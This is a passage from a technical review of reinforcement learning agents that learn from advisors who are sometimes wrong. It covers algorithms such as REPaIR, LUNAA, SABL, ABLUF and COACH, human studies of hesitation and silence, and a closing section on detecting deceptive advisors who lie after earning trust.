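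| 100% | beat 6, lost to 3 | beat 1, lost to 6 | beat 3, lost to 5 |

REPaIR helped most when the advisor was usually wrong. With perfect feedback, it did worse than most settings of action biasing and half the settings of control sharing. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues explain that an agent with high trust can take full advantage of perfect labels, and they consider REPaIR's weaker results here acceptable given its gains elsewhere. REPaIR probably did worse partly because it wrongly inverted and discarded some labels, like the one in the example above.

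The paper's summary is more favourable than its table. It reports that REPaIR matched or exceeded most settings in 83% of cases for action biasing and control sharing, and in all cases for policy shaping, but these figures count ties as successes. They also give equal weight to every trust value, including some that hardly anyone would choose for a competent advisor. With control sharing, REPaIR did not significantly beat any setting when the advisor was 60% or 80% correct.

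With REPaIR, policy shaping and action biasing outperformed ordinary Q-learning only when at least 60% of states had correct feedback, and control sharing did so only at 80% and above. Feedback that is always wrong is as useful as perfect feedback once reversed, but REPaIR mostly limited the damage from bad advisors and didn't learn from them.

In the test on a physical robot, an arm had to find and grasp a cup on a four-by-four grid. The advisor was a camera system that approved each movement that brought the gripper closer to the cup. The gripper fully blocked the camera's view in a quarter of the positions and partly blocked it in another eighth, so the advisor's errors depended on the state. Over 40 episodes, policy shaping with REPaIR scored 1,788 on average, compared with 1,680 at C = 0.8 and 1,027 at C = 0.2. With only five runs of each, the differences were not significant (p = 0.44).

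### Repeatability, hindsight and hesitation

Scherf and colleagues adapted the idea to recommendations in an algorithm called LUNAA. It applies the same hindsight score g to the recommended action and also uses two signs that don't depend on reward.

One is repeatability. The agent stores the last ten recommendations for each state. If n of the N stored recommendations are for the same action, that action's repeatability is

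c = max(0, (n/N − 0.5) / 0.5)

Ten out of ten gives 1, eight out of ten gives 0.6, and five or fewer give 0. The other sign is how certain the advisor seems, scored from 0 to 1. The score, b, falls when the person takes longer to answer or moves their face more while deciding. Trust in the recommendation is the lowest of the three scores:

trust = min(c, g, b)

One low score is enough to make the agent distrust the advice, even if the other two are high. This is cautious, but it causes more false alarms. If each score wrongly flagged 10% of good recommendations, independently of the others, the agent would distrust about 27% of them.

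LUNAA also has a self-confidence value that rises on a fixed schedule, like the robot in the earlier study by Koert, Kircher and colleagues. The agent rejects a new recommendation with probability β, which is the larger of 1 − trust and its self-confidence. If the advisor is silent, the agent consults a stored model of past recommendations and follows it with probability 1 − β. These probabilities come from the published algorithm, but one equation in the paper swaps them, so an agent built from that equation would follow stored advice most often when its trust was lowest.

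Scherf and colleagues first tested LUNAA in the grid world described earlier, where the advisor gives bad advice in a single state. When the advisor chose at random among the three wrong moves in that state, LUNAA using only the repeatability and hindsight scores learned significantly faster than an agent with only the self-confidence schedule, and faster than one without an advisor. When the advisor always recommended the same wrong move, this version of LUNAA did no better than the schedule (p = 0.605), so both learned more slowly than the agent without an advisor.

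The repeatability score can't detect wrong advice that is repeated, because ten identical recommendations give c = 1 whether or not they are correct. Hindsight helps only after the agent has found a better result in some other way, and small mistakes barely lower the hindsight score, g. If the wrong move adds two steps and lowers the best total from 95 to 93, g is still 0.99 when totals are measured on a scale that starts at −100.

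Scherf and colleagues then simulated hesitation. The advisor seemed unsure about 95% of its wrong recommendations and sure about 95% of its correct ones. With this information, the agent learned significantly faster than all the others, even when the wrong advice never varied. It could also cope with an advisor who seemed unsure about half of the correct recommendations. But with an advisor who seemed sure about half of the wrong ones, it learned more slowly than an agent without advice, so the benefit depends on people hesitating when they are wrong.

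### Do people hesitate when they are wrong?

To find out, Scherf and colleagues had 28 people advise a robot that was sorting objects into boxes. The first two rounds were designed to mislead people in the same way as the earlier sorting task by Koert, Kircher and colleagues. The boxes had labels matching the objects' two colours, but the correct box depended on weight. As intended, people gave worse advice about which box to use than about going to an object or grasping it.

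The researchers replayed the recorded advice to the different algorithms. LUNAA, using only repeatability and hindsight, learned significantly faster than the schedule and faster than an agent without advice. The robot's states explain why this seems to contradict the grid-world result. They included only the weight on the robot's arm and the position of its gripper. Heavy objects came in both colours, so people who sorted by colour recommended both boxes in the same state. Their repeatability score fell, even though they gave the same answer for the same object every time. If the states had included colour, the same advice would have looked perfectly repeatable. Whether an advisor seems repeatable therefore depends partly on how the designer has defined the states.

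How quickly people gave advice depended on whether they had a reason to doubt themselves. In the first round, nobody told them whether an object had gone into the right box. They chose a box in a median of 1.60 seconds, compared with 1.81 seconds for their other advice, which was more accurate. In the second round, they learned the result after each episode, and choosing a box took significantly longer than giving the other advice.

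In the third round, people knew that the robot was sorting by weight but didn't know the limits between light, medium and heavy. They took a median of 1.17 seconds to choose a box for objects they had already seen sorted and 2.56 seconds for new ones. Facial movements were less useful than response times for judging certainty. The researchers had to exclude seven bearded participants because the software read their faces poorly. Among the rest, faces moved slightly more for new objects than for familiar ones, but the score based on this movement did not clearly separate certain from uncertain advice.

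Even the response times would have barely changed the robot's behaviour. When Scherf and colleagues averaged the two scores, the median certainty was 1.0 for familiar objects and 0.90 for new ones. If the other scores were perfect, the robot would still follow a typical hesitant recommendation nine times out of ten.

In *Are You Sure?*, Scherf, Gasche and colleagues (2024) later measured hesitation more carefully. They asked 27 people which of two fruits was heavier or which of two briefly shown images contained more white dots. After each answer, the participants rated their certainty. The researchers trained classifiers to predict these ratings from video, sound and response times, and tested them on people who weren't in the training data.

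| Source of the judgement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All signals combined | 72.5% |
| Response time alone | 71.3% |
| Human observers | 69.6% |
| Speech alone | 62.5% |
| Gaze alone | 61.2% |
| Head movement alone | 60.3% |
| Face alone | 56.3% |

The combined classifier did significantly better than the human observers, who watched recordings of the answers without hearing the questions. It was not significantly better than response time alone, so a robot that measures response time would lose little accuracy without a camera. These results are averages, and participants differed widely. For one participant, response time gave 89% accuracy and the face 47%, while for another, the figures were 63% and 82%.

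A classifier that is right about 73% of the time should change the odds that a person is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7. In the grid world, where the simulated signs were 95% accurate, the factor was 19. The classifier also predicts uncertainty rather than error. Scherf and colleagues note that the two are often related but not the same, and that people can misjudge their own certainty. For example, the participants who sorted by colour gave advice about the boxes fastest when they had no idea that it could be wrong.

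The classifier became part of LUNAA's successor, LUNAA-TIP. *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis des vom BMFTR geförderten Vorhabens* (Koert, Kempf and colleagues, 2025), the final report of the German project behind this research, explains that LUNAA's self-confidence has the same value in every state. Late in training, the agent therefore doubts good advice even in states it has hardly visited. LUNAA-TIP also estimates how uncertain the agent's own policy is in each state, and the researchers compared five ways of measuring this uncertainty.

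In simulation, the agent learned faster with the new measures than with LUNAA. In experiments with a robot, 26 people gave advice that was sometimes wrong because the task was hard to see clearly. The results supported using the uncertainty classifier as a sign of unreliable advice. The robot was also more robust to wrong advice than one that trusted its own policy equally in every state. Koert and colleagues give no figures for these gains. A better estimate of the agent's own competence should help it handle an advisor's confident mistakes in states it already knows well, but it still has little basis for rejecting confident advice in unfamiliar states.

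### Advisors with different specialities

An agent with several advisors can avoid one advisor's weak spots by asking another. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, studied this with agents that have no reward signal and learn from a teacher's choices between two clips of behaviour. They used the model of human choice described earlier, in which a coefficient β measures how reliably a person picks the better option, but let β depend on the clips. Each of the four simulated teachers had a speciality and was less reliable on clips further from it.

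An existing algorithm, PEBBLE, learned from these teachers in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the final reward over five runs.

| Choice of teacher and question | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random teacher | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Best teacher for each question | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
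| Best teacher, similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Best teacher, similar and informative clips | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Choosing the best teacher more than tripled the reward for walking. The result for pole balancing is less certain because the gain is less than twice its standard error. In both tasks, the agent knew exactly how reliable each teacher was on every question. A real agent would have to estimate this, so the gains are closer to an upper limit than to what a working method would achieve.

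The last two rows address a problem with asking specialists to compare clips. If each clip falls within a different teacher's speciality, no teacher can compare them reliably. Asking only about similar clips avoids this, but comparing two very similar clips may reveal little about which behaviour is better. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suspect this is why the pole-balancing score fell to 580. The score recovered when the agent also favoured clips for which its reward estimates differed.

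### How finely should an agent divide the states?

To estimate an accuracy of about 0.8 with a standard error of 0.1, an agent needs 16 labels that it can check. It therefore needs 16 for a single estimate covering the whole Pac-Man board, 320 for separate estimates for 20 groups of states, and 160,000 for separate estimates for 10,000 states.

The number of labels is one difficulty. Another is that an estimate for a single state is of little use, because an agent that can check the advisor's answers there already knows roughly what to do. The estimate becomes useful when the agent can apply it to states where it can't check the advice itself. REPaIR and LUNAA keep a separate score for each state, so they can't do this.

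An agent can handle such an advisor by grouping situations and estimating the advisor's accuracy separately for each group. Suppose it keeps one estimate for positions where the ghost is next to Pac-Man and another for all the rest. For each group, it considers only two possibilities, that the advisor is right 95% of the time or 5% of the time, and it starts at 19 to 1 in favour of the first. Each mistake found by checking divides that group's odds by 19. If the advisor mistakes the ghost for a prize, two such mistakes next to the ghost bring the odds there to 19 to 1 in favour of the second. The agent can then reverse this advisor's labels in every other position next to the ghost, including ones it has never visited.

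But the groups have to match what the advisor misunderstands. If the designer had grouped positions by the number of pellets left, each group would contain about the same share of bad states. The agent would estimate an accuracy of 0.9 for both groups, and would have used twice as many labels to learn what a single average already showed. A designer therefore needs some idea of what might confuse the advisor, such as a robot's joint limits or an object's weight. An advisor that misleads on purpose could also put its errors in a group the agent trusts.

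An agent can limit the cost of dividing the states too finely by starting each group at the advisor's overall accuracy and moving away from it only as evidence arrives. If the overall estimate is Ĉ and the agent has checked m labels in the group, the group's estimate is

(k × Ĉ + correct labels) / (k + m)

where k sets how many checked labels count as much as the overall estimate. With Ĉ = 0.9 and k = 10, five mistakes in a row lower the group's estimate to 0.60, and nine lower it to 0.47, at which point the agent starts reversing labels. With k = 100, the strength of the prior that Erskine and colleagues used for each advisor as a whole, it would take 81 mistakes. A small k lets the agent discover a weak spot quickly but makes it more likely to see one where there is only bad luck.

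Researchers have suggested ways for the agent to find the groups itself. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues propose learning which states are similar, so that a robot could expect the same pattern of errors from an advisor in new states or even new tasks. Daniels-Koch and Freedman propose training a neural network to predict each teacher's expertise, or inferring it from how much a teacher's answers to similar questions vary, though their early attempts suggested that this is hard. Judging expertise by variation has the same weakness as LUNAA's repeatability score. A teacher with a firm misconception gives nearly the same answer to similar questions, so the agent would mistake the misconception for expertise.

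## Do simulated advisors make the mistakes that people make?

Most advisors in the experiments described so far were programs. Their errors are usually random, so they seldom make the same mistake repeatedly, as a person with a firm misconception can. People also react to the agent's progress, answer late and stay silent for their own reasons.

### How researchers build a simulated advisor

A simulated advisor is a program that starts with a policy that a researcher wrote by hand or another agent learned. After each action, the program comments with probability L. It labels the action "right" if its policy would have chosen it and "wrong" otherwise, then flips the label with probability 1 − C. For recommendations, Bignold and colleagues had the program replace the best action with a worse one at a chosen rate.

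Some researchers have preferred simulated users to human trials because simulations run quickly and let them set the advisor's accuracy and availability exactly. Yamagata and colleagues, for example, averaged 200 runs of 2,000 episodes each for their Pac-Man results. If an episode lasts 20 moves and the advisor comments on a fifth of them, the experiment needs 1.6 million labels. A person giving one label every two seconds would need 37 days without a break.

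This design assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in every state and every episode. The program also comments on a skilled agent as often as on a beginner, its labels never arrive late, and a missing label carries no information.

Some researchers base their simulated users on data from people. In their mountain-car experiments on stored advice, Bignold and colleagues gave their "realistic" simulated users the average accuracy and availability from an earlier human trial. Cruz and colleagues also took their simulated users' accuracy and frequency of advice from an earlier user study. These simulated users match people's averages but still make errors at random.

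Bignold and colleagues halved these figures for their "pessimistic" users. A right-or-wrong label from a realistic user, who is 48% accurate, carries almost no information. A label from a pessimistic user, who is 24% accurate, carries about 0.2 bits for an agent that knows to reverse it. The pessimistic advisor is therefore more harmful to an agent that trusts it but more useful to one that can estimate C.

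### Twenty-six people and one program

Cederborg and colleagues had people and a simulated advisor judge the same moves. Their 26 volunteers first played Pac-Man for five minutes and practised on one video. They then judged two five-minute videos, each on a different board, pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers had played the recorded games, winning some and losing others.

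The simulated advisor used a Q-learning policy that always won. It labelled the moves this policy would make as right and all others as wrong, but left moves it had not seen in training unlabelled. A new agent then played 1,000 games using one set of labels, with C fixed at 0.7. The scores below are the agent's expected reward if it always took the action it rated highest, averaged over those games.

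| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated advisor | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The simulated advisor added 18 points on each board, while people added 36 and 59. Cederborg and colleagues had expected people to do worse. They checked the labels and found that the simulated advisor had labelled good moves as bad when those moves belonged to a different winning strategy from its own. People seemed to accept several ways of winning. The simulated advisor's labels were sound in dangerous positions, where only one move escaped the ghost.

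The published margins of error treat all 780 learning runs as independent, although they came from only 26 people. Even if all the variation came from differences between people, the margins would be about 6 points on the first board and 22 on the second, which is still smaller than people's leads of 18 and 41 points.

The result reveals a flaw in this program that another design could avoid. Griffith and colleagues had adjusted the rewards so that each state had only one optimal action. A program could also approve every move whose Q-value is close to the best. The simulated advisor had a C of 1 when measured against its own policy but a lower C when measured against every winning policy, so it made errors at a rate that nobody had chosen.

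The conditions also made the task easier for people. Pac-Man paused after each move, so they had time to judge it, and they watched recordings instead of a learning agent whose progress might have changed their standards.

### What silence means

The volunteers gave no label on about 30% of moves, and Advise ignores silence. To test whether silence could be useful, Cederborg and colleagues gave the volunteers new instructions. They told half to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better and "correct" only when sure the move was the best one. Silence would then mean that Pac-Man had made no mistake. The other half received the opposite instructions, to press "correct" for reasonable moves and "bad" only for serious mistakes. Both groups judged mirror images of the earlier videos so that they would not recognise the games.

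Labels from the first group were less useful than before, with scores of 447 and 371. These scores are almost the same as the simulated advisor's, perhaps because the instructions led people to label moves in a similar way. People were asked to criticise any move short of the best, even if it was good enough to win. The second group's labels were about as useful as those given without instructions.

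The researchers also varied how the agent interpreted silence. Counting silence as "right" gave the best results, even with labels from people told that silence meant "bad". The survey by Zhang and colleagues reports instead that the agent's interpretation has to match the instructions people received. But the success of "right" may be weak evidence of what people meant by silence. The moves in the videos were better than random ones, so labelling every move "right" also worked better than labelling every move "wrong".

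Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, developed a way to infer what silence means for each trainer. Their model has an error rate ε, which corresponds to 1 − C, and two probabilities of silence. The trainer says nothing with probability μ⁺ after an action they consider correct and with probability μ⁻ after one they consider wrong. Allowing for errors of judgement, the probability of silence is

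(1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ if the action is correct

εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ if the action is wrong

Suppose a trainer usually praises good moves and ignores bad ones, with μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. The trainer then stays silent after 14% of correct moves and 86% of wrong ones, so each silence divides the odds that the move was correct by about 6. If the trainer instead criticises bad moves and ignores good ones, with μ⁺ and μ⁻ swapped, each silence multiplies those odds by about 6. Silence carries no information if μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, which is what Advise assumes.

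Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL) uses this model with values of μ⁺ and μ⁻ that the designer chooses. Inferring SABL (I-SABL) estimates them with expectation-maximisation. Once explicit labels have shown which moves are correct in some states, the agent can see whether the trainer tends to be silent after good moves or bad ones. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

Δ × log((1 − ε) / ε) + n₀ × w

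The first term is the Advise evidence from explicit labels. In the second term, n₀ is the number of silences after the action, and w is the weight of one silence, averaged over all the strategies the trainer might be using. Strategies that fit the record count more in this average. Neither algorithm receives any reward from the environment.

Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms with simulated trainers in a grid world with 192 possible target policies. The table gives the average number of steps before the agent identified the right one.

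| Simulated trainer | SABL, correct strategy | I-SABL | SABL, ignores silence | SABL, opposite strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises good moves | 65 | 69 | 153 | Usually failed |
| Mostly criticises bad moves | 51 | 76 | 191 | Usually failed |

Assuming the wrong strategy was worse than ignoring silence, because the agent took silence after a bad move as approval, or silence after a good move as criticism. Inferring the strategy avoided this, with a small loss of performance in the first row and a moderate one in the second. These trainers followed the model exactly, so people were a harder test.

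In the human studies, participants taught a virtual dog to run towards rats that appeared from different sides of the screen. In one study, the dog learned the complete policy in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and in 23% with a version of SABL that ignored silence. Only 26 people finished training at least one dog, but the difference was significant, so the benefit found in simulation also appeared with human trainers.

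How often trainers stay silent depends on who they are. Loftin and colleagues recruited many of their volunteers from dog-training groups, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad behaviour is common. Across their two volunteer studies, trainers followed this strategy in 125 of 227 sessions and commented on both good and bad moves in 93. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk commented on both in about 86% of sessions, leaving less silence to interpret. Very few people in either group mostly criticised.

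People also changed strategy partway through about 15% of the sessions in the first volunteer study. The most common change was from only rewarding successes to also punishing mistakes. One participant explained that the dog was new to the task at first but should have known better later. I-SABL assumes a fixed strategy, so it would misread some of this trainer's silences.

### Praise for near misses

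A flipped label is equally likely for a disastrous move and for one that is almost as good as the best. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, assume instead that people are more likely to praise an action the closer it is to the one they prefer. If d is the distance between the two actions,

P(praise) = μ⁺ × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

P(criticism) = μ⁻ × [1 − (1 − ε) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)]

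and the remaining probability is silence. Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the highest probabilities of praise and criticism, not of silence as in SABL. The constant ε leaves a small chance of criticism even for the preferred action, and σ sets how tolerant the trainer is. The table uses μ⁺ = μ⁻ = 0.9, σ = 1 and ε = 0.01.

| Distance from preferred action | Praise | Criticism | Silence | Share of labels that are correct |
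|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 1 | 55% | 36% | 9% | 40% |
| 2 | 12% | 78% | 10% | 86% |

This trainer is sensible, but their C is below 0.5 for near misses. With the per-action formula and Ĉ = 0.8, Advise would assign an ever higher probability to the neighbouring action being optimal. The one-best formula would still favour the preferred action if the agent tried both equally often, because the preferred action's count grows faster. The error may also do little harm, since a near miss is often nearly as good as the best action. A simulation that distributes the same number of errors at random could therefore overstate the harm such a person does.

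ABLUF, the algorithm of He and colleagues, estimates the preferred action with expectation-maximisation and adjusts σ to fit the trainer's record. They compared it with I-SABL in two studies with 40 people each. In one, participants trained a virtual dog to catch rats, and in the other they taught a lamp which of ten brightness levels they preferred for reading, watching videos and talking. ABLUF needed an average of 6.0 steps to learn each lighting preference, compared with 8.2 for I-SABL. ABLUF also did significantly better in the dog study.

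People who set the lamp themselves took 7.9 steps. They had to compare similar levels to find their favourite, and often went from a level that was too bright to one that was very dark. So a person who can judge an action may not be able to recommend the best one straight away.

He and colleagues also tested ABLUF with simulated trainers who did not follow its model. Each trainer's probabilities of praise and criticism were random, except that the best action was always the most likely to receive praise and the least likely to receive criticism. ABLUF still outperformed I-SABL, so the exact shape of the curve seems to matter little. But the advisor who mistakes the ghost for a prize does not meet even this weak condition. The model also needs a measure of distance between actions, which exists for brightness levels but not for Pac-Man's four directions.

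### Standards that change with the agent

A person's opinion of a move can also depend on what the agent did before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two episodes, the dog either walked through the forbidden squares, took a detour around them or followed the best route. In the third, every dog took the detour.

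Participants rated each step from −50 for the harshest punishment to 50 for the greatest reward. For the first step of the third episode, the median rating was 24 if the dog had previously crossed the forbidden squares, −23.5 if it had taken the detour and −18 if it had taken the best route. The step was the same in all three cases, but most people rewarded it only when it improved on what the dog had done before.

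MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage, the difference between an action's value and the average value of what the agent currently does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose three moves are worth 10, 6 and 0 points. If the agent nearly always makes the worst move, the middle move has an advantage of about 6, and this trainer praises it. Once the agent nearly always makes the best move, the middle move has an advantage of about −4, and the trainer criticizes it. The best move's advantage falls from about 10 to about 0 as the agent adopts it, so the trainer gradually stops praising it.

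This could explain why several earlier studies found that people give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues note that tiredness is another explanation. The difference matters to an agent trying to interpret silence, which is a good sign if praise stops because the agent has learned the move, but means nothing if the trainer is tired. A simulated advisor with a constant L shows neither kind of decline.

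Their algorithm, COACH, uses each comment as an estimate of the advantage and changes the probability of the action accordingly. One of the researchers used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. TAMER, an older algorithm that learns to predict feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction, sometimes lost behaviours it had learned. In one test, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still near a ball, then praised it once for staying still. That reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so the robot lowered its estimate and moved. With COACH, any praise makes an action more likely. But the trainer knew how the algorithm worked, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how untrained people would do.

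Changing standards also make C harder to estimate. Suppose a trainer gives 100 labels to a beginner. Of these, 70 are correct and 30 are praise for moves that are better than usual but not optimal. The trainer's next 100 labels, given to a skilled agent, are all correct. An agent that checks all 200 labels against the optimal policy would estimate that C rose from 0.7 to 1, and might conclude that the trainer had become more reliable when only the trainer's standard had changed.

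### Labels that arrive too late

The figures for the "realistic" mountain-car users come from a small trial reported in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020). The researchers asked ten people to label a learning agent's moves and ten others to recommend moves, after explaining the best strategy to everyone. Participants had half a second to respond at each step, though they could adjust this time somewhat. They stopped when they thought the agent had learned the task or got tired themselves.

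| | Right-or-wrong labels | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48.5% | 94.9% |
| Share of steps with advice | 26.9% | 47.3% |

People who recommended moves gave advice on more than twice as many steps in total (p = 0.037). The difference in the share of steps that received advice was less certain (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues called it significant using a threshold of 0.1146, which matches the p-value of another result in the same paper. The difference in accuracy was far too large to be chance. However, the trial also collected little advice. People advised on an average of only 9.15 steps each, or fewer than 200 comments in total.

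The researchers suspect that many labels came too late and were applied to the agent's next move instead of the intended one. A late recommendation is often still correct, because the best direction in mountain car usually stays the same for several steps. A late label is less likely to be correct, because an untrained agent changes its action almost at random.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. About 66% of the labels were praise. If each label applied to one of the car's three actions at random, and only one action was best, praise would be correct a third of the time and criticism two-thirds of the time. Overall accuracy would then be 45%, close to the trial's 48.5%.

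Recommendations were least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes. This also suggests that the advice was delayed. A simulated user with the same average accuracy would spread its errors over the whole track, so it would not reproduce the repeated mistakes in a few states that make an advisor hard to correct.

Every participant who labelled moves gave more praise than criticism, with praise making up 57% to 100% of their feedback. This may be because people approve of bad moves, which would make their praise weaker evidence, or because they say nothing about bad moves, which would make their silence informative. Bignold and colleagues favour the second explanation, and it fits the dog trainers' strategy, but the share of praise alone can't show which is right.

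People labelled moves much more accurately in the studies by Loftin and colleagues, where a new rat appeared every two seconds and the right answer was obvious. The estimated error rates were 8.5% for volunteers and 3.4% in one of the Mechanical Turk studies, equivalent to C values of about 0.92 and 0.97. So C depends on the task, the time available and the way the agent matches comments to moves, as well as on the person. A value from one experiment is a poor guide to another with a different interface.

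An agent can also correct for an advisor's delay more easily than for an advisor's ignorance. MacGlashan and colleagues cite reaction times of about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, during which their robot made between 6 and 24 decisions. COACH therefore applied each comment to the decision six steps earlier and spread part of the comment's effect over the decisions before that. In the mountain-car trial, an agent that estimated only C would find a value near 0.5 and ignore the labels. This would protect it from harm, but it would also discard labels that might become useful if shifted back by a step.

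### Adding human faults to a simulation

B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark for learning from preferences, gives its simulated teachers a wider range of faults. These teachers compare two clips of an agent's behaviour. One type gives the wrong answer at a fixed rate, and another skips the comparison if neither clip shows enough good behaviour. A third discounts rewards from earlier in the clip, so recent events count for more. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward ten steps before the end counts for 35% as much as the same reward at the end.

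The short-sighted teacher makes systematic errors, which random flips cannot reproduce. If a clip starts well and ends badly, this teacher may undervalue it every time, so asking again doesn't correct the error.

Adding faults makes a simulation more varied, but the researcher still has to choose their form and size. If the researcher also gives the algorithm a matching model, the test shows only that the algorithm can recover what the researcher put in. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that, in tests of COACH and competing algorithms with synthetic feedback, convergence depended on whether the feedback matched the algorithm's assumptions.

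### Which results hold for people

Two findings from simulations also held with people. In the Pac-Man study, policy shaping sped up learning with C fixed at 0.7, even though that value was only a guess at the volunteers' accuracy. Having the learner infer what a trainer's silence meant also helped with real trainers, at least when many of them preferred praise to criticism. Both studies used small tasks in which people had time to respond.

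The evidence is weaker for estimating C during learning. Yamagata et al. and Erskine et al. found that their agents could identify a bad advisor and even reverse its labels, but their Pac-Man advisors made independent errors at a constant rate. A person who expects more as the agent improves would break that assumption without being unreliable. The errors in the home-sensor experiment were real, but they didn't come from people.

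The methods for several advisors have the same gap, because Yamagata et al. and Chhan et al. tested theirs on simulated groups. The sorting study with 28 people is more informative about errors that depend on the situation, but the researchers replayed recorded advice, so participants could not react to what the robot learned from them.

To test these methods on people, researchers would need a task with a known optimal policy, so that they could measure each person's accuracy in each state and at each stage of training. Mountain car is such a task, and Bignold and colleagues already recorded accuracy by state. A longer trial could compare an agent's running estimate of C with the participants' real accuracy, and show whether the agent discounts bad advice before the person gets tired and stops.

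## Can an agent tell a mistaken advisor from a hostile one?

An agent that estimates C learns how often its advisor is wrong, but not why. Some papers still call an advisor "adversarial" based on its error rate alone. Yamagata and colleagues use the word for trainers whose C is below 0.5. *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025) models deliberately incorrect advice as a fixed, independent probability of error on each recommendation.

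### The easiest opponent

The easiest hostile advisor to handle is one who always lies. Suppose the agent can check labels and starts at even odds between a constant liar and an advisor whose labels are correct with probability C = 0.8. Each false label is five times as likely to come from the liar (1 against 0.2), so if the first two labels are false, the odds are 25 to 1 that the advisor is the liar. The agent can then reverse every label.

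A random advisor wastes more of the agent's effort. By the earlier calculation, the agent needs about 13 checked labels to identify one, and it then can't get useful advice by reversing the labels.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) builds the reversal into learning from preferences between clips of behaviour. Each expert has a trust value, which works like β in the earlier model of human choice but can also be negative. Training tends to raise this value if the expert's answers agree with the learned reward model, move it towards zero if they are unrelated, and make it negative if they are opposed. A negative value reverses the expert's answers. In synthetic tests where most experts were reliable, the method learned the reward the right way round about 99% of the time. Without a reliable majority, it may learn the reward in reverse, because reversing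 the reward and every trust value fits the answers equally well. An expert who lies at random half the time gets a trust value near zero, so the method can ignore their answers but can't learn from them.

### An advisor who waits for trust

A more capable opponent makes its errors depend on something the estimator leaves out. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) analysed an advisor whose motives are uncertain and who becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. In some situations, the advisor then benefits from exploiting that credibility to deceive. Such a change in behaviour violates the assumption that C is constant, because the advisor's past accuracy no longer predicts whether its next label will be correct.

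Suppose the agent starts with a flat beta prior over C and has checked fifty labels, all correct, on choices where a wrong move loses Pac-Man one or two points. Its mean estimate of C is 51/52, so another "right" label multiplies the odds that a move is the better one by 51. The advisor then says "right" to a step into a corridor where the ghost will trap Pac-Man. Based on its own rewards, the agent gives this step a 10% chance of being the better of two moves, or odds of 1 to 9. The label raises the odds to 51 to 9, a probability of 85%. Pac-Man takes the step and loses 500 points, while the fifty correct labels can have saved at most 100 points in total.

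One lie barely damages the advisor's record. The table shows what happens if the advisor repeats the lie in other corridors that look the same to the agent.

| Lies already discovered | Estimated C | Odds multiplier | Agent's belief in the bad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 51 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.96 | 26 | 74% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 17 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 13 | 59% |
| 4 | 0.91 | 10 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.89 | 8.5 | 49% |

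An agent that always takes the more probable move enters five traps and loses 2,500 points before its own judgement prevails.

The agent wrongly treats labels on trivial choices as evidence about high-stakes ones. An advisor who planned to lie only about high-stakes moves would have given the same fifty labels, so those labels can't make such an advisor less likely. If the agent had started with a 10% chance that the advisor was of this kind, the first false label would have multiplied the odds by at most 7.5, and Pac-Man would have stayed out of the corridor. This caution also makes the agent give less weight to an honest advisor's labels on high-stakes moves. To avoid that, the agent can keep a separate record for high-stakes choices, where the advisor gains trust only by giving helpful advice.

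### Lies that most advisors share

Several advisors who agree on a lie violate two other assumptions: that advisors err independently and that most of them are better than chance. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, tested this case with simulated evaluators, 80% of whom reported false rewards. In a grid world where reaching the goal earned 20 points and stepping into lava lost 50, the majority reported 10 points for a worthless candy square and a loss of only 1 for lava. Agents that used the mean or the median of the reports pursued the candy. In a separate test with ten possible actions, Dawid and Skene's method worked well when 20% of evaluators were biased but failed when biased evaluators were a majority.

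Ghasemi and Crowley's own method occasionally compares the evaluators' reports with a trusted fact, z, such as the true penalty for lava. It then updates each evaluator's weight:

w ← w × e^(−η × |report − z|)

One check in the lava reveals a gap of 49 points. With η = 0.5, a rate from another of the paper's tests, that gap divides a liar's weight by about 44 billion. The agent recovered a good policy even when four-fifths of its evaluators were false. When all of them were false, it had no truthful reports to learn from.

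The checks can catch a lie only if they cover its subject. In the grid world, the trusted fact was about lava, so an evaluator who was honest about lava and lied only about the candy would have passed.

The same limitation applies to a theorem in the paper about evaluators who adapt to avoid detection. To retain influence, such an evaluator must keep its average bias at or below 2σ, where σ measures the noise in the trusted check. Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that the evaluator is no longer effectively adversarial. But if σ is 1 point, an evaluator could misstate a 50-point danger in one state out of 25 and still have an average bias of 2. It would lie only in the dangerous state, which violates the assumption that an advisor is equally accurate in every state. To catch it, the agent has to concentrate its checks on states where a false report would do the most harm.

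### The same labels from a false belief

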